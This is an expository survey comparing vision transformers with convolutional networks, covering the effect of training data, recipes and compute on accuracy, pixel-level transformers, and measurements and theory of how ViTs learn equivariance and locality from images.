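Attention versus convolution is only one possible reason why a ViT and a CNN reach different accuracies on the same photographs. The two networks usually also differ in training time, training images, augmentation and hardware. The experiments that made ViTs famous varied several of these at once, and later experiments held more of them fixed.

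A ViT can match or outperform a CNN for different reasons. If a CNN leads with a million training images and a ViT catches up when trained on a hundred million, the ViT has learned from the extra images what was already built into the CNN, so data has substituted for inductive bias. If the ViT leads when both train on the same images, in the same way and with the same amount of compute, its inductive bias suits the task better, at least with that many images.

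### From 1.3 million images to 303 million

Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed the standard text transformer as little as they could. Their network receives the patches and one additional learned vector, and a classifier computes the label from that vector's final state. They built Base, Large and Huge models with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. ViT-L/16 is the Large model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They compared their models with ResNets, the standard family of CNNs at the time, using a version from an earlier project called Big Transfer (BiT).

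The networks were pretrained on three labelled collections: ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes; its superset ImageNet-21k, with 14 million in 21,000 classes; and Google's in-house JFT-300M, with 303 million in 18,000 classes. They were then fine-tuned, which means that the final layer was replaced and the network was trained a little longer on the target task. The table shows the resulting accuracy on ImageNet.

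| Pretraining images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% |

Trained on 1.3 million images, the ViTs scored a few points below ResNets of comparable size, and the Large ViT did worse than the Base one. On the larger collections, ViTs overtook the ResNets. Going from 14 million to 303 million images added 2.0 points to the Large model but only 0.2 to the Base one.

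Because the three collections differ in their pictures and labels as well as in size, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings throughout. ViT-B/32 runs slightly faster than ResNet-50. It did much worse than ResNet-50 when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. ViT-L/16 and a larger ResNet showed the same reversal.

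That threshold is specific to one training recipe. The researchers added no extra regularisation when training on the small subsets, where the ViTs overfitted more than the ResNets. They also measured accuracy by fitting a linear classifier to the frozen network's features with only a few labelled images per class, which is a different test from fine-tuning.

The ViT catching up with the ResNet is a clear case of data replacing inductive bias. Its lead on 90 million or more images is a stronger result. Both networks saw the same images, so the lead suggests that the ViT's bias was more useful than the ResNet's once images were plentiful. How far this extends to CNNs in general depends on how good a CNN the ResNet was.

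### The margin in accuracy and the margin in compute

The best-known comparison is between large models pretrained on all of JFT-300M. Compute is measured in core-days, each equal to one core of Google's TPUv3 chip running for a day.

| | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 | BiT-L (a CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.76% | 88.55% | 87.54% |
| ImageNet with cleaned-up labels | 90.54% | 90.72% | 90.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.90% | 94.55% | 93.51% |
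| 19 varied tasks, 1,000 examples each | 76.28% | 77.63% | 76.29% |
| Pretraining cost in core-days | 680 | 2,500 | 9,900 |

ViT-L/16 leads BiT-L on ImageNet by 0.22 points, or 110 of the 50,000 test images. The two are level on the cleaned-up labels and on the 19 varied tasks. ViT-H/14 has a clearer lead of about one point.

The difference in compute is far larger, with ViT-L/16 using about a fifteenth of BiT-L's core-days. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the training schedule, the optimiser and other settings also affect this figure, so they ran a controlled study of seven ResNets and six ViTs, all pretrained on JFT-300M. They measured compute in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). To reach the same average accuracy on five datasets, the ViTs needed a quarter to a half of the compute that the ResNets did.

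In the study, ViT-L/16 nearly matched the largest ResNet's ImageNet accuracy with less than half the training compute: it reached 87.12% with 1,567 exaFLOPs, while the ResNet reached 87.22% with 3,306. Among models trained with less compute, ViT-L/32 scored 84.37% with 196 exaFLOPs, and a ResNet trained with 199 scored 82.12%.

If architecture accounts for a factor of two to four, a factor of roughly four to seven remains from the original fifteen. Training schedules and other settings probably explain most of that. Hardware may also contribute, because core-days measure time on a chip, while exaFLOPs count operations. In the same group's timing tests, ViTs ran about as fast as similar ResNets, but large ViTs used memory more efficiently and could process more images at once.

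The controlled study is the best evidence in the original work that the less constrained architecture had the more useful bias. The ViTs outperformed the ResNets with comparable data, optimiser and compute, although the ResNet design was about five years old by then.

### Giving a CNN the transformer's training recipe

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, tested how much of the gap came from that old design. They started from ResNet-50 and adopted design choices from transformers one after another, without adding attention, to produce a new CNN called ConvNeXt. The accuracies below are for networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

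| Change, each added to the ones before | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe | 76.1% |
| Training recipe from vision transformers | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed between the stages | 79.4% |
| Image cut into 4 by 4 patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Separate spatial filter for each channel, wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6% |
| Spatial filter moved to the start of the block | 79.9% |
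| 7 by 7 filters instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of a different kind | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for downsampling | 82.0% |

The training recipe alone contributed 2.7 of the 5.9 points, without changing the functions ResNet-50 can represent. It lengthened training from 90 passes through the data to 300, changed the optimiser, and added strong augmentation, including methods that blend two images or paste part of one into another.

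The remaining 3.2 points came from architecture, but little of that gain came from relaxing the constraints that separate CNNs from ViTs. Only the larger filters clearly loosened locality. They added 0.7 points, with no further gain beyond 7 by 7. ConvNeXt's filters also stay the same for every image, so a CNN can close the gap on ImageNet without the content-dependent mixing weights that attention provides.

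Liu and colleagues mainly compared their CNN with the Swin Transformer, whose smallest version scored 81.3% with about the same number of operations. Swin restricts attention to local windows and shrinks its feature maps from stage to stage, as a CNN does. The CNN's higher score therefore shows that CNNs can be competitive, but it is weak evidence on whether having fewer constraints helps.

A comparison with the plain ViT is more relevant. For this, Liu and colleagues built a version of ConvNeXt that keeps the same resolution throughout, as a ViT does, and matched the ViT's number of parameters and operations.

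| Parameters | ViT | Single-resolution ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| 87 million | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| About 305 million | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The two are practically equal when trained on 1.3 million images, a scale at which the original ViTs were less accurate than ResNets. The original ViT-B/16 reached 77.9% with that training set, even though its fine-tuning used larger images. The 81.8% in the table comes from training the same architecture with a later recipe and no additional images.

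So part of what looked like a need for hundreds of millions of images was a need for a better recipe. Augmentation, which is also an inductive bias, evidently did some of the work here that convolution does in a CNN. (The ViT accuracies come from other groups' publications, so the recipes are similar rather than identical.)

The ViT did not regain its lead with more pretraining data either. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k's 14 million images, a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for a ViT-B/16 of nearly the same size. An older CNN, a BiT ResNet with more than ten times as many parameters as the ConvNeXt (937 million), also reached only 85.4%. The largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8%.

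### Four billion images and the choice of chip

ConvNeXt's results left open whether CNNs fall behind on much larger datasets, where a fixed constraint might hurt performance. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this with NFNet, a purely convolutional family from about the same time as the first ViTs. Without changing the architecture, they pretrained it on JFT-4B, a dataset of roughly 4 billion labelled images.

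The largest model reached 90.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and 90.4% with an additional augmentation method. The best published NFNet without extra data reached 86.8%. The table compares the 90.3% model with published ViTs and lists compute on Google's newer TPU-v4 chip.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining cost in core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (a CNN) | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 |
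| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Smith and colleagues also found that the NFNets' error on held-out images from JFT-4B kept falling as compute grew, following a straight line on log-log axes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had seen the performance of their ResNets level off earlier than that of ViTs as the training set grew, but this plateau seems to have been specific to those ResNets rather than caused by convolution itself.

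The comparison is less controlled than it looks. Other groups tuned and trained the ViTs, using JFT-3B, a slightly smaller dataset. Smith and colleagues estimated the ViTs' compute requirements on TPU-v4 by timing the original code. They also chose NFNet, whose designers had optimised it for that chip.

The models rank differently by training compute on the older TPUv3 chip. The NFNet would take about 250,000 core-hours there (the paper prints 250, evidently meaning thousands), compared with the published 210,000 for ViT-g/14 and 230,000 for SoViT-400m/14. The NFNet thus needs about 19% more core-hours than ViT-g/14 on TPUv3 but about 8% fewer on the newer chip. Differences of this size in training compute are therefore not evidence about inductive bias.

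Smith and colleagues see no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs beat pretrained CNNs in a fair evaluation. That seems right for ImageNet accuracy. The same results also count against the intuition that fewer constraints should mean worse generalisation, because the ViTs did as well as a CNN without its built-in structure. With billions of images, the data made up for the ViTs' weaker inductive bias, and neither architecture still had a clear advantage.

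### Transformers on single pixels

A ViT still groups neighbouring pixels into patches. Making every pixel its own patch removes this structure. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, using learned position vectors so nothing in the network indicates which pixels are neighbours. They compared the resulting model with ViTs of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

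| Dataset and model size | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet at 28 by 28 pixels, Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet at 28 by 28 pixels, Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet at 28 by 28 pixels, Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The pixel version of the ViT did better in every row, and it also made smaller errors when estimating depth from photographs. More data cannot explain this, since both versions trained on the same images, and CIFAR-100 has only 60,000 in total, including the test set. On this evidence, the pixel version, which has less locality, had the more useful bias.

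The weakness of that argument is that the pixel version also did much more computation per image. Replacing 2 by 2 patches with pixels gives four times as many items to process and sixteen times as many pairs for attention to score. The experiment does not separate the effect of this extra computation from the effect of removing locality.

At a fixed number of items, patches are clearly better than single pixels. With 196 items, a ViT can cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels using patches of 16 by 16, but only an image of 14 by 14 using single pixels. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the patch size while keeping the number of items fixed, the pixel version performed worst because its input kept so little of the picture.

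Shrinking the ImageNet pictures could have reintroduced locality, because the usual method averages neighbouring pixels. A test of this kept single pixels from the original pictures and discarded the rest. The accuracy of the Base model with 2 by 2 patches fell from 75.7% to 70.5%, while that of the pixel version fell only from 76.1% to 75.6%.

Another experiment suggests that grouping neighbouring pixels into patches matters more than position vectors. Nguyen and colleagues took a standard ViT with 16 by 16 patches and swapped pixels within each image before dividing it into patches, using the same swaps for every image. With nearly all pixels displaced, accuracy on full-sized ImageNet images dropped from 82.8% to 57.6%. Leaving out the position vectors had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

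The shuffle destroys locality, but the pixel version works well without built-in locality. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the shuffle hurts performance by removing the benefit of weight sharing. A ViT applies the same weights to every patch, which helps if the third and fourth pixels have the same relative position in every patch. After the shuffle, their relative position varies from patch to patch. The pixel version still shares weights across positions, so its success shows that a vision model can do without built-in locality but leaves open whether it can do without weight sharing.

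Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to larger pictures in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*. They trained DeiT-Base, a ViT-Base with an improved training recipe, on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Patch width in pixels | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items per image | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.2% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

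Accuracy rose each time the patches were made smaller, though most of the gain came before they reached 4 by 4 pixels. In a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, using single pixels gives 256 times as many items as using 16 by 16 patches, and about 65,000 times as many pairs of items. Wang and colleagues considered this too much computation for a ViT, so they switched to Adventurer, a model built on Mamba. It processes items in sequence and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of items. With Adventurer, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.6%.

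Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to avoiding the information loss caused by patches. This is doubtful for ViT-Base, which represents each 16 by 16 patch with as many numbers as the patch contains, so its first layer need not lose any information. The extra computation per image is at least as plausible a cause. Even with that computation, the result is below the 86.8% that NFNet, a convolutional network, reaches without extra data, although NFNet is a larger model.

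### Merging attention with the feed-forward layer

ViTs contain another piece of fixed structure, which has nothing to do with images. Each attention layer, which mixes patches, alternates with a feed-forward layer, the small fully connected network that processes each patch separately. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, merged the two by putting a nonlinear function $\sigma$ inside attention:

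$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\sigma(x_j W_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for patch $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. If all of a head's attention weight is on the patch itself, the formula reduces to a feed-forward layer. If $\sigma$ is nearly linear over the values that occur, it reduces to ordinary attention. Each head can therefore learn either role or something in between. Kim and colleagues call the resulting network uViT and widened it to have about as many parameters as a ViT.

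| Size | ViT on ImageNet | uViT on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Small, about 20 million parameters | 53.64% | 67.11% |
| Base, 80 to 86 million | 74.22% | 74.90% |
| Large, 289 to 303 million | 77.33% | 77.18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the strict division of labour limits the performance of small models because it fixes in advance how many parameters go to each role. The pattern was similar on two other large datasets. If they are right, loosening this constraint helps small models most, without additional data.

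The large gap is hard to trust because the ViT baseline scores so low. The small ViT in Liu and colleagues' comparison has almost the same number of parameters and trained on the same 1.3 million images, but it reached 79.8%, about 26 points more than the baseline. The training recipe that Kim and colleagues used for both networks apparently works very badly for a small ViT. It may work better for the uViT, perhaps because the uViT is wider. At the two larger sizes, where the baselines are closer to the usual figures, the two networks score about the same.

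The evidence that uViT has less inductive bias is also questionable. Kim and colleagues reasoned that a less biased model should adapt better to new datasets, found that uViT mostly did, and took this as strong evidence of weaker bias. But uViT could just as well have adapted better because its bias was equally strong and better suited to those datasets.

### Backbones and matched comparisons in 2025 and 2026

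ViTs now lead among general-purpose backbones, which are pretrained networks that supply image features to other systems. The widely used baselines in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) include ViT versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of backbones derived from a single ViT with 7 billion parameters. The family clearly outperformed other backbone families on dense prediction, such as labelling every pixel, and matched them on classification.

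This group still includes CNNs. The DINOv3 family has smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts that learned to reproduce the outputs of a large ViT. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, the large model trained on 1.689 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, and the Base versions of the smaller models have 86 million parameters for the ViT and 89 million for the ConvNeXt. Because the ConvNeXts learned from a ViT, their performance doesn't show what a CNN would learn from those pictures by itself. ViTs may also dominate for practical reasons. Smith and colleagues mention that a transformer can use similar components for images and for other kinds of data.

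Comparisons that match the two architectures on size and pretraining are rarer. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* includes one between two CLIP models, a ViT with 86.5 million parameters and a ResNet with 87.2 million. Both were pretrained on the same 400 million image-caption pairs with the same objective. The new task was to estimate how far one picture had been rotated and shifted relative to another. The ViT was more accurate when there were many training examples, but the two were about equal when there were few. So even after this pretraining, the CNN's constraints still helped when examples of the new task were scarce.

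The broadest recent comparison comes from medicine. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a CNN and a ViT on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional scans. Both models learned without labels, by reconstructing hidden parts of each scan. The team then tested both on a wide range of medical tasks.

The CNN was better at tasks that depend on exact location. It had the best average over 34 datasets for segmentation (outlining organs or tumours) and was the only pretrained model to beat nnU-Net, a strong system trained from scratch for each dataset. The ViT was better at retrieving similar scans and writing reports, and it had the best average rank over eight classification datasets. Harsy and colleagues report that large-scale pretraining increased these differences.

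This supports the idea of a more useful bias better than any of the ImageNet results, because the data and the objective were the same and the best model depended on the task. The classification result is the weakest part of this evidence, because the differences between the leading models were within the statistical uncertainty, and CT-FM, a convolutional model pretrained with a different objective, had practically the same average score as the ViT. Harsy and colleagues suspect that learning by reconstruction suits CNNs badly when the task concerns the whole scan. If so, the comparison measures how well each architecture fits the objective.

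*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) finds a similar interaction in systems that answer questions about pictures. It concludes that the backbone's inductive bias matters when the pretraining objective does not encourage the network to preserve spatial information.

Architecture also matters less as pretraining grows when the goal is to resemble the brain. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, examined more than 600 vision models. For each one they fitted a linear formula that predicts recordings of brain activity from the model's internal features, then tested it on pictures left out of the fitting. The recordings came from eight datasets and included electrodes in macaques and brain scans of people. The researchers described the effect of pretraining with the curve

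$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the similarity to the brain, $X$ is the number of training images, parameters or operations, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $X$ grows, $S$ approaches the ceiling $E$. More training images helped more than more parameters did.

With little pretraining, the architectures differed widely in their similarity to visual cortex. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the visual system, scored high almost from the start, while ViTs scored lower. The gaps narrowed as pretraining grew, and at larger scales ViTs could overtake CORnet-S. Since most architectures ended up with similar scores near the ceiling, this is mainly another case of data replacing inductive bias. However, these scores don't measure classification accuracy, which can improve without a network becoming more similar to the brain.

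## How a network without built-in symmetry learns it from images

If training images can replace the inductive bias of convolution, a trained ViT should have learned some of the properties that a CNN has by design. Researchers have looked for two of these, shift equivariance and locality, in trained networks.

### Equivariance error as a rate of change

Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance with the Lie derivative. Move the input by a small amount $t$, run the network, move the output back by the same amount, and see how fast the result changes with $t$:

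$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\; T'_{-t}\, f(T_t\,x)$$

Here $T_t$ moves the input and $T'_{-t}$ undoes the corresponding movement of the output. If $f$ is equivariant, the result is the same for every $t$ and the derivative is zero.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional picture has brightness $h(u)$ at position $u$. A filter that doubles the brightness turns the shifted picture $h(u-t)$ into $2h(u-t)$. Shifting back gives $2h(u)$, which does not depend on $t$, so the error is zero. A second filter that multiplies the brightness by the position turns the shifted picture into $u\,h(u-t)$. Shifting back gives $(u+t)\,h(u)$, which grows with $t$ at the rate $h(u)$, so the error is as large as the picture itself.

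A shift should leave a classifier's scores unchanged, so there is no output to move back. The derivative is then the rate at which the scores change as the image moves. Gruver and colleagues square it, divide by the number of outputs and average over many images to get the local equivariance error. The same procedure works for rotation and shear. If the derivative is zero for every image, large shifts cause no error either, since they consist of many small ones. A small but nonzero derivative does not guarantee this.

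### Accuracy and equivariance in 410 classifiers

Gruver and colleagues applied this measure to 410 pretrained image classifiers, including CNNs, ViTs and networks with neither convolution nor attention. Classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower error under shifts. CNNs and ViTs of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in this error. The pattern was similar for rotation and shear, and for two other measures that used shifts of up to 10 pixels.

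Gruver and colleagues also compared ways of reducing the error. An architectural change, the blurring layer that Zhang had added to ResNet-50 against aliasing, reduced it, but they conclude that larger models, more training data and better training recipes matter more. For one CNN, ResNeXt-50, however, they describe the gain from a new recipe or more data as only "on par" with the layer's. The new recipe included blending training images or pasting a piece of one into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

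These were existing models that differed in many ways, so the correlation does not show that equivariance makes a classifier accurate. A network that gave the same scores to every image would also have an equivariance error of zero, so a low error is not always a good sign. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found a milder form of this problem, in which networks can become invariant to one kind of transformation by becoming less sensitive to changes of any kind. An accurate classifier can't ignore its input altogether, though, so the comparison probably still supports its main result, that a good ViT's class scores are about as steady under small shifts as an equally good CNN's.

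### Why other measurements favour CNNs

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured equivariance within the network's layers and reached a different result. They shifted an image, took one channel of a layer's output, and compared it with the channels that the original image produced in the same layer, after shifting those by the same amount. The score is the correlation with the best-matching channel. They tested four CNNs, one ViT and one MLP-Mixer (a patch-based network without attention) on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The ViT and the Mixer were less translation-equivariant than the CNNs in the early and middle layers.

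The two studies are compatible because a network's output can be steadier than its inner layers. For example, in the same study, the ViT had less rotation equivariance than the CNNs in its intermediate layers but the most of all six models after the final pooling step. Model size also affects outputs and inner layers differently. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models had steadier outputs, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues found that wider CNNs had less equivariant intermediate layers but about the same invariance at the end.

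The size of the shifts also matters. Bruintjes and colleagues moved images by 1 to 32 whole pixels, while the Lie derivative measures the effect of movements far smaller than a pixel. ReLU disturbs only fractional shifts, so whole-pixel tests miss much of the aliasing in CNNs that the Lie derivative detects. Whole-pixel tests can also be difficult for a ViT, because with patches 16 pixels wide, only two of the 32 shifts move the image by a whole number of patches.

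More recent measurements also show the largest difference in the early layers. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) tested how well a linear map can recover a layer's spatial pattern after a small random shift, rotation and change of scale. A score of 1 means the pattern is fully recoverable. ResNet-101 started at 0.94 and fell to 0.51 in its last layers. ViT-B/16 started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47, not far below the CNN.

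The low starting score may partly result from the method. The shifts were at most 5% of the image, or 11 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide image, which is less than one patch. Such a shift moves much of the detail within each patch, and a ViT represents that detail in its channels, not in the arrangement of its patches. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) showed in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that Lin and colleagues' score treats information as lost when a transformation mixes channels, even in an exactly equivariant network.

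Schlesinger and colleagues found a similar weakness in the local equivariance error. Computing it requires an assumption about how the output should transform, and under the usual assumption, a network with exact rotation equivariance ranked below an untrained one. This affects measurements of hidden layers more than the comparison of 410 classifiers, because class scores should not change when the image is transformed.

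Schlesinger and colleagues' own test needs no such assumption. It measures the similarity between the features of each pair of images, repeats this for transformed copies of the images, and compares the two sets of similarities. If the transformation only rotates or reflects the feature space, the similarities do not change and the score is 1. A lower score rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a score of 1 does not prove it. They found that training on rotated copies made the final layer more consistent on most of their tasks, in both ViTs and CNNs. The exception was adding colour to grey photographs, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position.

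### What the training images contribute

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the effects of architecture, augmentation and data. They compared the features of an image with those of its transformed copy and scored invariance as

$$\text{Inv} = \frac{b-d}{b}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two sets of features and $b$ is the typical distance between two unrelated images. If $d$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.8, invariance is 0.875.

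They applied this score to one small CNN (ResNet-18) and one ViT, before and after training on ImageNet. The trained ViT was slightly more invariant to shifts than the trained CNN. The untrained ViT was also more invariant than the untrained CNN. This is possible because convolution makes features move with the image (equivariance) rather than stay the same (invariance), and the untrained CNN's features did move predictably.

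Training increased invariance to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, but reduced invariance to rotation and shear. Standard augmentation added only a little invariance to shifts. Bouchacourt and colleagues examined which transformations best turn one ImageNet picture into another of the same class. Training had increased invariance to the transformations that account for differences within a class and reduced it for the others. These results suggest that most of the invariance comes from the variety within each class. A network trained on pictures with dogs in every part of the frame learns to ignore position, but if nearly all the dogs are upright, the pictures do not train it to ignore rotation.

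Training on shifted images improved accuracy even in a network with built-in equivariance. ResNet-18 reached 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet without augmentation and 69.1% with random shifts of up to 30% of the image, close to the 70.1% it reached with standard random crops of varying size. Some of this gain may arise because a shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame.

### Local attention and a map of the image

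Locality is easier than equivariance to see inside a ViT, because the attention weights show where each patch gets its information. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) calculated the attention-weighted average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it draws on. A head that spread its weight evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image would average about 117 pixels, while one that used only the four adjacent patches would average 16.

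In ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M, some attention heads in the lowest layers were local and others reached across the image. In the highest layers, all the heads had a long reach. The most local heads produced the features most similar to those in the early layers of a ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily as heads with a longer reach were included.

This learned locality depended on the amount of data. When Raghu and colleagues trained the two largest ViTs on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not develop local heads, and the models were much less accurate. They infer that using local information early is important for performance, but a lack of data could have caused both problems separately. Better training recipes have since made ViTs much more accurate on ImageNet alone, so the amount of data needed for local heads may also depend on the recipe.

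A ViT must represent which patches are neighbours before it can favour them. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in four ViTs with learned position vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many separate features. In the main model, 20 of 3,840 features served as coordinates. Most were active in one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the 20 covered the grid in order. Removing them reduced how often a simple classifier could identify a patch's exact position from the network's internal state, from 99.7% to 22.9%.

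The networks also rely on this map. Swapping the position features between patches, while leaving the image unchanged, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points. Nguyen and colleagues had found that a ViT trained without position vectors lost only 1.6 points, probably because their network could adapt during training, whereas Mannes and colleagues gave their networks wrong positions after training.

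Many newer ViTs use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, instead of adding a position vector. Position therefore affects the attention scores only through the offset between two patches. Mannes and colleagues switched the rotations off in the first half of the layers in four such networks, and the remaining layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. These networks apparently get absolute position from the edge of the image. A simple classifier applied to an early layer identified the row or column of border patches 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 14% to 56% for interior patches. Kayhan had found that CNNs use the border in a similar way.

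### How gradient descent can find the groups

None of this explains why training produces a spatial map, since the training objective contains no term for neighbours. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) proved in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* that training produces one in a simplified case.

The artificial images consist of $D$ patches divided into groups of $C$ patches each, and the network has no built-in information about the groups. Every image has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. In each image, all the patches in one randomly chosen group contain the signal $y\,w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed vector. Each patch in the other groups has a small chance of containing $+w^*$ or $-w^*$ at random. All patches also contain noise. The signal is like a dog's nose that covers several adjacent patches, and the random features in the other groups are like misleading scraps in the background.

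Suppose there are 36 patches in nine groups of four, and the label is $+1$. The signal group has four features of $+1$, and six of the other eight groups each contain one $-1$ by chance. Adding all the features gives $4-6=-2$, which has the wrong sign. Adding the features within each group and cubing the sums gives $4^3=64$ for the signal group and $(-1)^3=-1$ for each of the six others, for a total of 58. Cubing favours features that occur together, but it only helps if the network groups the patches correctly.

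The network in the theorem has one attention layer with one head:

$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma\Big(D\sum_{j=1}^{D} S_{ij}\,\langle v, X_j\rangle\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=z^p+\nu z$$

The vector $v$ detects the feature in patch $X_j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the attention weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$. The power $p$ is odd and at least 3, and $\nu$ is a very small number. Unlike in a real ViT, the attention weights depend only on position. A softmax computes them from a learned score $A_{ij}$ for each pair of positions.

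Jelassi and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, gradient descent very probably trains the network to give each patch's $C$ highest scores $A_{ij}$ to the members of that patch's group, and to predict the labels of new images correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows. A number of examples polynomial in the size of the patch vectors is enough.

The proof divides training into three phases. In the first, $v$ turns towards $w^*$ while the attention scores hardly change, so the network still sums over the whole image and often predicts the wrong sign. In the second, the error increases the attention scores. Two patches of the same group carry matching features whenever their group has the signal, whereas patches from different groups match only by chance, so scores within groups grow much faster. In the third, once patches attend mainly to their own group,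 $v$ grows again and the remaining error disappears.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a transformer can classify these images correctly without finding the groups, using attention scores that point to the wrong patches. The model class contains both solutions, so the soft bias towards finding the groups in the data comes from gradient descent and the starting weights.

If a later task has the same groups but a different feature, the pretrained network can keep its attention weights and relearn only $v$. The number of examples it needs then grows as a power of $\log D$, whereas any method without information about the groups needs a number that grows as a power of $D$.

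The groups need not be adjacent patches. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, Jelassi and colleagues rearranged small blocks of each picture, in the same way for every picture. Two CNNs did badly when the blocks were small, but a ViT whose patches fitted inside the blocks was as accurate as before. Its position vectors looked disordered, but when the researchers reversed the rearrangement, neighbouring patches had similar vectors, as usual. The ViT had therefore learned which patches were neighbours in the original pictures, whereas a CNN's architecture fixes which parts of the input it treats as neighbours.

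The theorem covers a much simpler network than a real ViT, with attention based only on position. A small ViT with this restriction still reached 68.9% on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version. The assumptions about the data matter more. When the patches were random noise and a small convolutional network assigned the labels, a ViT reached a low test error, but its position vectors did not reflect the groups. Good accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has found the spatial structure behind the labels.

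### Rotations missing from the training data

Learned symmetry can come close to built-in symmetry when the training data cover the symmetry fully. Gruver and colleagues took a ViT pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images and fine-tuned it on handwritten digits rotated by every possible angle. Its test error was 1.14%, lower than that of four of the six networks with built-in rotation symmetry in their comparison. However, the best of the six had an error of 0.68%, and the ViT had the benefit of pretraining.

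The training and test digits both came at all angles, so this experiment doesn't show whether the network could apply rotation to a digit it had only seen upright. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) examined a version in which some digits appear at all angles during training and others at only a few. A fully connected network, a CNN and a ViT all failed to generalise to the missing angles.

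The paper explains the failure with a theory of infinitely wide networks. In this theory, a network succeeds only if the known angles are close enough together and the classes differ enough. A digit at a missing angle then resembles its own class at a nearby angle more than it resembles any other class. The network fills the gaps between known examples and does not transfer the idea of rotation from one digit to another. The paper concludes that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. This conclusion may be too strong for pretrained networks, which the theory does not describe.

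Large pretrained ViTs show the same dependence on what their training images contain. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 by transforming an image, extracting its features, reversing the transformation on those features and using them to label every pixel. The overlap with the correct labels was 0.762 for untransformed images and 0.760 after a shift that wrapped around the edges, but 0.456 after a quarter turn.

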